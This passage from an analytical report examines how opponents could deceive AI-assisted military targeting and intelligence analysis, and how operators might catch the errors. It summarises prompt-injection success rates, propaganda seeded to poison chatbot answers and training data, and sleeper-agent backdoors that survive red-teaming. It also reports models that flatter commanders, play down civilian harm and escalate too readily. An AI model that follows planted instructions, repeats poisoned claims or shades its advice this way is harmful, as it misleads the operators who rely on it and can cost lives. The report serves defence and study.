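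The survey cites much higher success rates from other tests, above 60 per cent against agents with several tools and between 50 and 80 per cent against commercial coding agents. Part of the gap is probably because Khodayari and colleagues used instructions they had found on the web, most of them built from a few stock phrases. Researchers who design their own attacks can fit them to the task, as a capable intelligence service would. Some of the survey's figures also come from tests on older models.

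The problem persists in newer models. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark published in October, tested 19 models with 41,824 attacks on long tasks. A substantial fraction succeeded, and greater capability alone did not make a model more resistant. The models rarely refused openly, so even when an attack failed, the person in charge might not have learned of the attempt.

A low success rate offers limited protection because an opponent can easily repeat the attempt. Suppose an agent reads 50 planted documents and has a 1 per cent chance of following the instructions in each. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that it follows at least one is about 39 per cent. At 8 per cent per document, it is over 98 per cent. The outcomes are unlikely to be fully independent, since a model that ignores one version of a text will probably ignore a near copy. An opponent would therefore have to vary the wording,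 and each new version would give defenders another chance to notice the attack.

### False text in open sources

Planted text can also mislead a model by being false, even if it contains no instructions. Like other poisoned data, it can enter through training or through the sources that a model consults. A false page published in the morning could affect a model's search that afternoon, but it could not affect the model itself until the next round of training.

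Most of the evidence involves Russia. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that a group of websites known as the Pravda network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more to get into training data than to reach human readers. The developers who wrote the paper filtered the network out of their own model's data. They cite a 2025 audit in which ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false stories in about a third of their responses.

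There are also signs of planning. Lautman's *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies* relays Bloomberg's reporting on leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under Western sanctions. The plans included imitation Wikipedias and reference sites for AI developers' software to collect, and one operation aimed at Germany involved more than 200,000 web pages. The plans show intent, but a contractor has reasons to exaggerate what it can deliver.

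In July 2026 the British think tank Demos published a test of five models, from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral. It questioned them on 50 propaganda stories from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which the late mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin founded. Lasi.lv's *Pētījums* reports that 16.6 per cent of answers used the material in a way that could help spread it, 30.9 per cent discussed it without disclosing the sanctioned source, and 52 per cent rejected or rebutted the claims. OpenAI replied that it had retired the model Demos tested and had never included it in the public ChatGPT service.

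An answer that doesn't show its source is a particular problem for analysts. An analyst who sees a Prigozhin organization in the footnotes will be suspicious, but the same claim without a citation looks like background knowledge.

Models do worse on subjects that few reliable outlets cover. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), from the Global Disinformation Index, examined 128 answers each from Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on such subjects. About 70 per cent of them repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites. GDI chose these subjects because they were weak spots, so the figure does not describe chatbots in general. When the German broadcaster NDR put 30 queries to chatbots, they cited the Pravda network in only two, as Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports. (Chatbots can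 also repeat a story without citing it.)

Intelligence questions are often closer to GDI's weak spots than to ordinary news. Thousands of journalists write about a presidential election, but perhaps nobody writes about the cargo of a particular freighter, so an opponent who publishes a few pages about that freighter may supply most of what a search can find.

The language of a conversation also affects how well a model resists disinformation. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) tested models adapted for languages of the former Soviet Union and found that the Ukrainian-oriented one resisted Russian disinformation least when the conversation was in Russian. The Russian-oriented model rejected it most strongly. A model's national origin is therefore a poor guide to its reliability, and an analyst may learn something by comparing its answers to the same question in two languages.

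A large number of sources can give false reassurance. Suppose five web pages each have a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. If they are independent, all five will be wrong one time in 3,125, but if four copy the fifth, all five will be wrong one time in five. The press coverage of the Chinese ship is a harmless example. A chatbot could cite a dozen newspapers in several countries, all relying on the same four anonymous people.

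### How exposed are military systems?

These tests used civilian tasks and mostly public chatbots, so their percentages do not apply to Maven or GenAI.mil. A military system may read only approved databases, and classified networks are harder for outsiders to reach. There is still reason to expect some of the same weaknesses. Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* reports that a former senior official told CNN the government's internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". The ship case involved public information alongside secret signals, so at least one military analyst's chatbot drew on material that outsiders could have written.

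Another danger is that an opponent could learn what analysts are searching for and where they are finding little, and so know where a few false pages could do the most damage. An intrusion disclosed on 24 November 2026 suggests how this might happen. IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Exposes System Used by US Spies To Track Social Media* reports that someone broke into an unclassified system that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence use to analyse public data. Officials have not disclosed what the intruders saw, and there is no report that they changed any data, but a security adviser quoted in the article noted that analysts' searches could reveal their priorities and blind spots.

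The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, gives the fullest list of risks. In its *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that a decision-support system built on the most capable general-purpose models shapes the choice before any person considers it. They add that the commercial models in such systems may not have been tested enough for security and reliability.

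Adversaries could poison a model's training data or feed it misleading inputs, such as spoofed sensor readings. They could also exploit "sleeper agents", which are models with a backdoor that turns them against their operators when a particular trigger appears. Research suggests that such hidden behaviour can survive standard safety measures, including tests by a red team, a group that plays the opponent to find weaknesses.

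They also describe ways a model can drift from its operators' aims without enemy involvement, several of which an observant opponent could exploit. A model may learn to favour targets that are easy to confirm over those that matter, which would make cheap, conspicuous decoys more effective. A model rewarded for following existing doctrine may do badly against unusual tactics, which an opponent could choose for that reason. A model's output may match what commanders want to hear, for example by playing down the likely harm to civilians. Models may also recommend escalation too readily, a tendency researchers have found in simulated nuclear crises under time pressure. This tendency would help a third country trying to start a fight over a ship.

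The remaining items concern people and institutions. Rosen and Anderson-Samways expect automation bias to be worst when a system combines several steps of analysis into a single recommendation. They also list confirmation bias (the habit of accepting whatever fits one's expectations), the gradual transfer of reasoning to the machine, and the resulting loss of skill. Confirmation bias may have made the ship report more convincing, since the United States was at war with Iran partly over nuclear weapons and a shipment of nuclear parts would have made sense to readers.

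Their memo says that experiments with advanced models have produced the technical failures on the list, and that these failures could plausibly affect military operations. It does not estimate how often they would occur in a system such as Maven, so it is more useful for deciding what to test than for judging how dangerous current systems are.

### Using models to catch deception

Language models can also find mistakes and deceptions that overworked people miss. The main example is the strike on a school in Minab, which former military officials blamed on people, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). The school had its own website and was active on social media, Military Times reported. A model that compared each proposed target with public sources might have found this in seconds. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands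 of targets* describes hopes that AI will close such gaps.

The potential saving in labour is large. Suppose a list of 1,000 targets contains ten with outdated entries, and a model flags nine of those ten along with 5 per cent of the other 990. At 20 minutes each, people could check the 59 or so flagged targets in about 20 hours, whereas checking the whole list would take 333 hours. They would miss one of the ten outdated entries, compared with about nine if they spent the same 20 hours checking targets chosen at random.

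After the Minab strike, Palantir upgraded Maven to review its underlying intelligence again before making recommendations, according to Bloomberg reporting that Keating cites. The change is aimed at outdated data. There are no published figures for how many errors it catches or how it performs on planted data.

Propaganda tests suggest that models have some ability to recognize planted stories. In the Demos study, they rejected or rebutted false claims in about half of their answers. *The SMeL Test* (2025) gave models a reliable and an unreliable source and told them to ignore the unreliable one when writing a summary, but no model fully kept it out. The models in that test are now more than a year old, but the result suggests that telling a model which source to distrust is not enough. If someone already knows a source is unreliable, it would be safer to leave it out of what the model reads.

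A second model that searches the same web as the first is also a weaker check than it appears, because it may find the same planted pages and confirm the error. An opponent who learns that the other side looks for school websites can create one for an arms depot. However, mistaking a real school for a depot is far worse than mistaking a depot for a school, because it kills the children inside, whereas the other error may spare a depot for a day while someone looks again.

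## How well would deliberate deception work against trained operators?

To mislead an operator through a machine, an opponent has to fool the machine without the operator catching the error. Researchers have mostly studied these two problems separately. Psychologists measure how people respond to a machine's accidental errors, and computer scientists measure how often a crafted input fools a model, usually with nobody reviewing the model's output. Few have tried to deceive a person and a machine working together.

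Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, measured how rarely research on adversarial examples (inputs crafted to make a model err) deals with human-related topics. They took a public list of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples from 2021 to 2025 and narrowed it to 5,719 by searching titles and abstracts for 15 words connected with people. They then used software to compare the abstracts with descriptions of six human-related topics, and checked the results by hand. Nine papers, fewer than one in 1,000 of the original list, dealt meaningfully with any of the six. Four were about trust in AI, three about ethical and social questions, and two about human perception. None was about how attacks affect people's decisions or about systems with a human in the loop.

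The search could have missed papers that discuss operators only in their main text. The list also covers only one branch of computer science, and armed forces may have classified results. The count therefore supports only the narrow conclusion that people who design attacks on AI models rarely test those attacks on the models' users.

### Checking a drone against its own camera

Much of the research that does include a deceiver concerns satellite navigation. A spoofed drone can fly far from its route while the operator's map shows it on course. The University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* describes the team's 2012 test as the first unequivocal demonstration that an outsider can take over a drone with false signals. A few months earlier, Iran had claimed to have captured an American military drone this way, but the claim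 was unproven.

Around 2018 and 2019, a team at Duke University tested whether operators could detect spoofing using the drone's camera, which films the ground at the drone's true location. Thirty-six volunteers aged 19 to 34 each completed two 18-minute sessions in a simulator. They supervised three drones in one session and six in the other, steering them around hazards and counting road intersections whenever a drone reached a target. Sometimes a drone turned at least 30 degrees off course while the map showed a false position, and a warning of possible spoofing appeared 10 to 20 seconds later. Nearly half of the warnings were false, so the volunteers had to compare the camera picture with the map and decide whether to take over the drone and send it home.

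The volunteers had no formal training, yet they recognized 78 per cent of the real attacks and 84 per cent of the false alarms. They still lost at least one drone in 12 of the 72 sessions.

If attacks were rare, operators performing at the volunteers' rates would send home many more working drones than attacked ones. For example, if only ten of 1,000 warnings concerned real attacks, operators would catch about eight of the ten but also send home about 158 drones whose navigation was working.

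Volunteers made the fewest errors when they checked by comparing road patterns. *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols* (Elfar, Zhu and colleagues) analysed 641 checks from the experiment and found that volunteers who used roads were wrong 15.0 per cent of the time. The error rate was 19.3 per cent for those who looked for a distinctive landmark and 20.4 per cent for a change of terrain, such as a coastline. The volunteers chose their own method, so some of the difference may come from where they used each one. A later analysis, *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection* (Zhu, Cummings and colleagues, 2019), identified two dominant patterns of behaviour during the checks and found no significant difference in how often they led to the right answer.

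Volunteers with more video game experience did better. Those who took longer over their checks did worse, perhaps because they spent the extra time on the hardest cases. Supervising six drones instead of three had no measurable effect on how accurately volunteers detected spoofing, but hazard damage to their drones more than tripled. An overloaded operator may handle deception well but do worse at another part of the job, which a study of detection rates alone would not show.

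The Duke results probably overstate how well operators would detect deception. A warning followed every real attack, so the volunteers only had to check a drone that the system had already pointed out. The camera footage was always accurate. The turns were also sharp enough to notice easily, since people can detect a change of direction of about two degrees. Elfar and colleagues assume in their own mathematical model that a careful attacker would introduce small deviations that grow slowly, which would be harder to detect than the attacks the volunteers faced.

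### Military operators and a monitor that can fail

Military researchers began studying the same problem a few years earlier. AFCEA's *Cybersecurity for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Missions* describes work by Barry Horowitz, an engineer at the University of Virginia (not the Horowitz of the aircraft-identification study). His team built a monitor called Sentinel, which checks a drone for illogical behaviour, such as a route change the pilot didn't order. The team and the MITRE Corporation then ran tabletop exercises with active military drone pilots at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. When Sentinel reported an attack, it also suggested a remedy, such as switching from satellite navigation to a less accurate system that tracks the drone's own movements.

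The pilots found the alerts useful, but they did not always respond as the researchers expected. One said he would end the mission anyway, because other parts of the attack might not have started yet. Another wanted a cybersecurity expert on call. A third worried that the opponent might have attacked Sentinel itself, in which case following its advice would make things worse.

Kim, Horowitz and colleagues (2018), summarizing the group's findings to date in *Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems*, reported that operators without special preparation could not respond to a detected attack in time or reliably choose a remedy. The operators were unfamiliar with the attacks, the remedies, and the possibility that the attacker would react to their response.

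The most direct military evidence comes from *Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios* (Gay, Horowitz and colleagues, 2019), in which 32 US Air Force officers operated an unmanned ground vehicle in eight simulated missions. The monitor, Sentinel, sometimes gave no alert during an attack and sometimes raised a false one, so the officers had to decide how far to trust it as well as the vehicle.

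The officers coped well with false alerts, and the researchers rated 95.3 per cent of their responses highly desirable. When an attack came without an alert, the officers took longer to respond and their decisions varied much more. The researchers rated 17.2 per cent of these responses less desirable and classed 21.9 per cent as over-reliance. The percentages fit 64 responses in each condition, two from each officer. If so, 14 responses to attacks without an alert showed over-reliance, and three responses to false alerts fell short of highly desirable. With so few responses, the true rate of over-reliance could easily be anywhere from about 14 to 33 per cent.

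An opponent who can avoid triggering the monitor therefore seems more likely to succeed than one who sets it off. Even so, most of the officers' responses to attacks that triggered no alert were not over-reliant. The officers grew more suspicious and looked for more information, so something in the vehicle's behaviour must have made them doubt it.

The more suspicious the officers were, the slower and less desirable their responses tended to be. The attacks themselves may explain this, since a vehicle that behaves strangely makes people suspicious and also makes the right response harder to find. Gay, in *Operator Suspicion and Detection/Response to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Systems*, adds that alerts alone did not make operators suspicious, but prompted them to look more widely for information, and what they found could then raise their suspicion.

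The Virginia group next studied drones. Kim and colleagues planned 12 surveillance missions to find casualties after a battle. Three would include an attack without an alert, and another three an alert without an attack. The hypothetical attacker would change the drone's route and could also tamper with the control station's display to hide the change. SERC's final report, *Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems* (2020), describes tests with pilots recruited at the Air Force Institute of Technology. The tests focused more on how pilots chose among remedies after an attack and confirmed that a remedy had worked than on whether they would notice an attack.

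All of these military experiments involve controlling a vehicle. An officer can see that something is wrong when a vehicle leaves its route, but an analyst who approves a strike on a good decoy may notice nothing odd. The West Point cadets faced a task closer to target identification, but the wrong advice they received was random.

### Pilots who received no warning

Research on airline pilots has found similar results. *Safety vs. Security* (2019) summarizes earlier simulator studies in which pilots under attack were less able to monitor the flight, though warnings helped. In one study, pilots faced several attacks on navigation and flight-management systems during a single flight. They identified most of the attacks but missed some.

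*GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (Durieux, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) reports the most recent experiment, in which 30 student pilots made three flights in a simulated Cessna without receiving a warning. On the first flight, false headings and distances led towards the wrong airport. On the second, an approach to Tampa in poor visibility, false readings led towards a parallel runway. On the third, the speed reading fell to zero shortly after take-off.

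The students took 46.7 seconds on average to respond, long enough for the aircraft to cover about 2.5 kilometres at the speed planned for the first flight. The most advanced group responded in 42.0 seconds and the beginners in 52.3, and the advanced pilots also made fewer serious mistakes. They tended to report more confidence in satellite navigation than the others, although the difference was not statistically significant. But in the cockpit, they were the ones who compared several instruments and used the radio when unsure. People can therefore trust a system highly and still check it carefully.

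None of the students seems to have suspected spoofing at first, and all of them initially assumed that a radio or navigation instrument had failed. Experience made them quicker to notice that something was wrong, but no less likely to look for evidence confirming their first explanation. The researchers treat the findings on these biases as exploratory because a single analyst coded them without a validated measure.

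Instrument failure was also a reasonable guess on two of the three flights. Aircraft normally measure airspeed from air pressure, which false satellite signals do not affect, so a pilot who knows this has good reason to blame the instrument when the speed reading is wrong. Another limitation of the simulator helped the students, because the researchers could not falsify the moving map, which kept showing the aircraft's true position. But they also deliberately left out warning systems and air traffic controllers, either of which might have caught the problem sooner.

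Operators may find deception harder to recognize when it comes through a machine that acts like a teammate. *An Empirical Exploration of Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams* reports that drone crews in a simulation recovered better from failures of ordinary automation than from failures of an autonomous teammate. The researchers suggest that the crews took longer to identify the teammate's odd behaviour, or that they trusted the teammate too much.

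Two laboratory experiments tested deliberately misleading AI advice on civilians. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) found that their more than 200 participants trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones. Most participants judged an answer by the explanation that came with it. In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) had 75 students answer trivia questions in teams of three, each with an AI assistant. The teams scored lower once the assistant began to mislead them, although they gave its answers less weight as its errors mounted.

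### What has to go right for the opponent

To steer trained operators through their machines, an opponent must fool the machine without the operator noticing, and the resulting error must serve the opponent. Unless the opponent can repeat the deception, it may succeed only once.

Secrecy is the main obstacle to fooling the machine, since an opponent can rarely practise on the real model. Military receivers can also use encrypted satellite signals, which are much harder to imitate than the civil signals in Humphreys' demonstration. In flight tests over Georgia in December 2014, Horowitz's team changed a real drone's route, corrupted its position data and took control of its camera. But the attackers were researchers with access to the aircraft, and they had planted some of the attacks on board.

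Secrecy gives much less protection against decoys, because an adversary can copy a real launcher without knowing anything about the enemy's software. Russia's foam drones have fooled radar in Ukraine, and decoy guns misled AI-assisted targeting in the Zhurihe exercise. There is good evidence that false targets work, but much less evidence for inputs crafted to exploit a particular model.

Whether the operator notices a deception depends heavily on independent sources, meaning information that the opponent does not control, such as the Duke volunteers' camera or the student pilots' moving map. These sources make deception harder, because an opponent who has to falsify several sources consistently has more chances to make a mistake. But an independent source helps only if the operator consults it and interprets it correctly. The Duke volunteers had accurate camera images and a warning that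 identified which drone to check, and they still misjudged 22 per cent of the real attacks. An opponent may also be able to falsify the second source, as in the missions that Kim and colleagues planned, where the attacker could tamper with both the route and the display.

The Air Force experiment gives this premise direct military support, though only for vehicles that misbehave. None of these experiments asked trained targeting staff to review false targets that a thinking opponent had chosen for them and could change in response to their decisions. The true miss rate in that situation could be well above or below the 22 per cent that happens to appear in both the Duke and Air Force results. (The two figures measure different things, so their agreement is a coincidence.)

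The third premise is that the operator's error helps the opponent, and trained scepticism matters most here. A sceptical operator can misjudge what is happening and still choose a safe response. The Air Force officers did this when Sentinel raised false alerts, so an opponent trying to provoke a blunder by triggering such alerts would usually have failed. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* reports that experienced fighter pilots could tell reliable drones from unreliable ones in the same group, although nobody was trying to deceive them.

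It is unclear how common such scepticism is, since Gay and colleagues write that armed forces normally train operators to trust their systems. A cautious response can also be what the opponent wants. The pilot at Creech who would have ended his mission was being careful, but ending it would have helped an opponent who wanted the drone to stop watching a road. The Duke volunteers who sent home drones that nobody had attacked would have helped such an opponent in the same way.

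The military evidence is mixed on whether operators' mistakes help their opponent. At Zhurihe, the decoys led one side to reveal its guns, which clearly helped the other. The experiments rated responses by how well they served the operator's mission and did not measure what an opponent would have gained from the mistakes.

Repetition matters because most single attempts will probably fail. Suppose a decoy fools the model half the time, the operator misses 20 per cent of the model's errors, and half of the missed errors help the opponent. On average, one decoy in 20 then succeeds, and an opponent who puts out 20 has about a 64 per cent chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent.

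But operators who discover the deception will change their behaviour. If they check more carefully and miss only 5 per cent of the model's errors, the success rate falls to one decoy in 80. Fan and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper that attacks become less effective in this way because visible errors reduce trust, and an attacker cannot use the model to mislead an operator who no longer relies on it. In their simulation, which involved no human subjects, more frequent attacks were not always more effective. Durieux and colleagues cite two earlier cockpit studies in which trust in a system fell after a simulated attack on it.

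This objection is weaker in war than in a trivia game, where players learn the correct answer after every round. An air force may need weeks to find out that it destroyed a dummy, if it ever does, and a unit that discovers the trick may not warn the others in time. Lost trust can also help an opponent that follows its decoys with real forces.

Some deceptions work even after the target learns of them. Ukrainian air defence crews know that many of Russia's drones are unarmed decoys, but they must treat each one as armed until they can tell the difference, because a mistake could kill people on the ground. This is the best military evidence that an opponent can repeat a deception many times, but it comes from radar and air defence, so it does not show whether an analyst would keep accepting an AI system's false targets after learning about the decoys.

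## What helps operators notice that the machine is being deceived?

An operator who knows that the enemy uses decoys still has to work out which targets are fake. Researchers have tried several ways to help people catch a machine's errors. Their results show how these measures change the way people check the machine, but are weaker evidence of whether the measures would still work against an opponent who knew about them.

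### Judging before seeing the advice

Targeting software could hide its label until the operator has recorded a judgment, much as the West Point study did with its advice.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on 150 volunteers in Spain. The volunteers read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the probability of each defendant's guilt as high, medium or low. A supposed AI system assessed the first two cases correctly and the third wrongly. In the third case, 66.2 per cent of the volunteers who gave their rating before seeing the AI's assessment were correct, compared with 36.8 per cent of those who saw the assessment first.

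Most of this advantage disappeared once the people who had judged first saw the wrong assessment and could confirm or change it. At that step, 43.2 per cent of them gave the right answer, compared with 34.2 per cent of the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Of the 150 volunteers, 25 adopted the AI's answer. Another 67 must have settled on "medium", so the wrong advice left more volunteers in doubt than it convinced. In targeting, an operator in doubt might at least check again.

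Experts also change their first judgments. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that pathologists who had already made their own estimates from tissue samples gave them only slightly more weight than the AI's in their final answers, and that the AI's estimates influenced them more under time pressure.

A first judgment is therefore most useful if the operator cannot overwrite it. A unit could record it alongside the model's answer and send disagreements to someone else. In the earlier example of 1,000 vehicles, on an ordinary day the operator and the model disagree on 140, which would take about 47 hours to check at 20 minutes each. When decoys cut the model's accuracy to 50 per cent, the two disagree on 500. That jump would be a warning even before anyone knew which vehicles were fake.

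An opponent could prevent the warning by using decoys that also fool the operator, who would then agree with the software. Having operators judge first also takes back much of the work that the software saves them, and it doesn't help them notice a launcher that the software never put on the screen.

### Prompts that force a check

Judging first is one cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts a quick decision and makes the person think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve this purpose. Targeting software could keep the approval button inactive until the operator had opened an older image or written down one reason the label might be wrong.

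The same paper describes research in which people relied less on bad advice when they had to consider why it might be wrong. Users found the most effective versions the most frustrating. But forced checks do not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients were likely to become violent. All three forcing methods tested failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, and they were least effective for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

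A simple warning takes less time and gives some protection. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), volunteers classified invented tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells, with help from an AI that kept making the same kind of error. A general warning that AI can be wrong made volunteers less likely to adopt this bias, but volunteers with AI help still made more errors than those who worked without it.

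Wording made some difference in another of Vicente and Matute's experiments. Telling people that the AI was wrong 20 per cent of the time made them more critical than telling them it was right 80 per cent of the time. They also tested people after taking the AI away, because earlier work had shown that people keep making a biased system's errors on their own. An operator who has worked with a poisoned model may therefore need retraining after engineers replace it.

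A prompt that takes one minute adds almost 17 hours of work to 1,000 recommendations. An opponent who doubles the number of recommendations doubles this extra work, and commanders may then switch the prompts off. According to CNN's sources, senior commanders bypassed alerts about old intelligence before the Minab strike. A prompt that appears only when something specific is wrong, such as a vehicle with no tracks leading to it, would save time. But an opponent who learned what triggers the prompt could try to avoid triggering it.

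### Showing uncertainty and evidence

Operators might check more carefully if the display showed them when the model was unsure. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that people who saw the AI's confidence followed it more when it was right and less when it was wrong. Detailed reasoning from the AI did not immediately have this effect.

Another approach is to show the model's two most likely answers instead of one, so that the operator has to choose. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this on 122 questions about which the AI had low confidence. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the AI had answered correctly and by 5.3 points on those it had answered wrongly, but the smaller gain could be due to chance. There is therefore no clear evidence that the display helped people reject the AI's wrong answers.

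Both displays depend on the model being less confident when it is wrong, but deception can make it wrong and highly confident. In the earlier example, a crude plywood copy scored 0.94, the same as a real launcher. An operator who had learned to save time by checking only low scores would accept the copy as real without checking it.

Facts about the evidence are harder for an opponent to control than the model's confidence. A display can show when each image was taken, which sensors contributed, which ones are missing, and whether the object has moved since last week. An operator can read this in seconds if the system has kept the information, but searching for it in another database may take many minutes. An opponent can respond by moving decoys or attacking the databases, but both take more work than putting up a decoy and leaving it there.

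### When explanations help and when they mislead

Developers often propose that AI systems explain their recommendations, so that people can judge the reasons as well as the answer. The evidence is mixed. Vicente and Matute cite some studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance and others in which they increased it. They also cite a meta-analysis, which combined the results of many studies and found that explanations had no significant effect on how well people and AI performed together.

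Differences in how hard the AI's answers were to check may explain part of the disagreement. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. A route marked through a maze is easy to check because anyone can see whether the line crosses a wall. A paragraph about why a blurred shape is probably a launcher is much harder to check, because the reader still has to interpret the shape.

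People also look for the wrong things in an explanation. In a quiz experiment, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) compared the features of explanations that predicted a correct answer with the features that made people trust it. Only one feature, how well the explanation was grounded in evidence, ranked in the top six for both.

Even an accurate explanation can mislead the operator when an opponent is using deception. Suppose the software labels a truck a launcher and lists the tubes, the long chassis and the heat from the engine as the reasons. A good decoy would have all of these features, because the opponent built them to be noticed. The explanation would then direct the operator to the evidence that the opponent prepared.

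A better explanation would include something the operator can check against other sources, for instance that the vehicle first appeared on Tuesday and that no radio signals have come from it. It would also list what the software did not check. It would be quick to read, but following it up may take as long as any other proper check.

### Petrov and the value of a second source

The best-known case of someone rejecting a machine's false alarm is that of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. On 26 September 1983 he was on duty in a bunker near Moscow that received data from early-warning satellites. Shortly after midnight the system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The system had apparently registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as the flames of rocket engines.

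Ground radar was a good second source because sunlight on clouds does not affect it. But radar could not detect missiles until they rose above the horizon, several minutes after launch, so Petrov had to decide before it could confirm or refute the alarm. He relied instead on his knowledge of how a war would probably begin. He later explained that nobody would start one with only five missiles and that he doubted the satellite system, which was new, though he also said he had been far from certain.

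No one was trying to deceive Petrov, but an opponent who knew what he expected could have simulated an attack of a more believable size. His reasoning would also have led him to dismiss a real attack with five missiles. A person can use knowledge that the machine lacks, as Petrov did, but we can't tell from one lucky outcome how often such judgments are right.

A second source is most useful when it fails for different reasons from the first, but people do not always notice whether it does. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, quiz teams could consult two AI systems. They switched to a correct answer 82 per cent of the time when both systems gave it, compared with 68 per cent on average. But when one system agreed with a team's own wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other system's correct advice 64.5 per cent of the time.

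In the earlier example of a camera and a radar that the same decoys could fool, only eight of the 27 joint alerts were real launchers. Suppose the operators also compare each site with older photographs, and that this exposes three-quarters of the false targets but wrongly rules out one launcher in ten. About 12 alerts remain, of which seven are real, so the share of alerts that are real rises from 30 per cent to 61. Checking all 27 alerts at 20 minutes each takes nine hours. An opponent can weaken the check by putting decoys out weeks in advance, so that they appear in the older photographs too.

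### Training with wrong advice

Experience gives only limited protection. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3 per cent to 45.5 per cent among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7 per cent to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced ones.

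A military exercise in which the software always works has much the same effect as those first ten mammograms. The medical paper *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends simulations in which the AI gives deliberately wrong advice. Trainers could do the same with targeting software and add decoys, stale map entries and missing sensors. Kahn and colleagues also recommend, in their review of automation bias, that users meet a standard of understanding before they operate a system.

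Chinese military writers have made similar proposals. In April 2025, PLA Daily suggested adding deception to simulations and holding war games in which people practise spotting and overriding bad advice from machines. According to Defense One, later commentary proposed games that would let instructors see when officers override a wrong algorithm and have the officers explain why. Data recorded by units would also feed into performance scores. No public results show whether such training works.

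Asking officers for the reason is the best part of the Chinese proposal, because an officer can reject a decoy by luck. But the scoring could go wrong if instructors count only overrides of bad advice. If a game contains ten wrong recommendations and ten correct ones, an officer who rejects all 20 gets full marks for spotting errors but misses ten real targets. Games need plenty of correct advice, some of which should look suspicious.

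Training has a large advantage over prompts and forced checks because it adds no time to a live decision. But trainees learn to recognize only the deceptions their own side has thought of. An opponent can use a different one, or wait until trainees have forgotten the lessons. Vicente and Matute note that early failures can also make people too reluctant to use a good system.

### Hiding known test cases in live work

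Airports can keep testing baggage screeners after their training ends. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scan of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports a threat, the software reveals that it was a test. It also records misses so that the airport can retrain screeners who miss too many.

*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) studied this system at a European airport where screeners found 88 per cent of the inserted threats. Fifty-one screeners rated 600 of the test images and judged that 34 per cent had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65 per cent for images of loose items in a tray and 8 per cent for images of bags. Screeners who learn to spot such flaws may score well without getting better at finding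 weapons.

Inserted tests can measure how well people search and also help them find real targets. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students look for a rare letter among similar shapes. In one of their experiments, students found 68.0 per cent of the real targets without inserted tests and 75.6 per cent with them. In the first experiment, students with inserted tests took only about 8 per cent longer to decide that a picture contained no target.

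The benefit did not extend to targets missing from the tests. When students searched for two letters and the tests contained only one of them, they got no better at finding the other. Tests that use known decoys may therefore do little to help operators notice a new kind, and might even draw their attention away from it.

Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, found less benefit from inserted tests. They compared them with double reading, the usual practice of having two people read every image, using simple artificial pictures and volunteers who were not radiologists. With inserted tests, the volunteers found more targets but also raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell whether a target was present did not convincingly improve. In one experiment, they took 22.8 seconds to decide that a target was absent, compared with 13.5 seconds under double reading.

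Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, offer a likely reason. They combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets are rare, people mainly demand more evidence before reporting one, while their ability to distinguish targets from other things changes little. The effect was larger when people received feedback after every case, probably because nearly all of it indicated that no target was there. Inserted tests may counteract the effect by making targets seem more common.

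Militaries could adapt the method to targeting in two ways. To test for errors of omission, software could add an image of a launcher to footage that had raised no alert. To test for errors of commission, it could add a false recommendation to the queue and see whether the operator approved it. The second test carries a danger that airports do not face, because an approved recommendation could lead to a missile strike. The software would have to withdraw the recommendation immediately after the operator's decision, before it reached a commander, a shared map or the data for training the next model.

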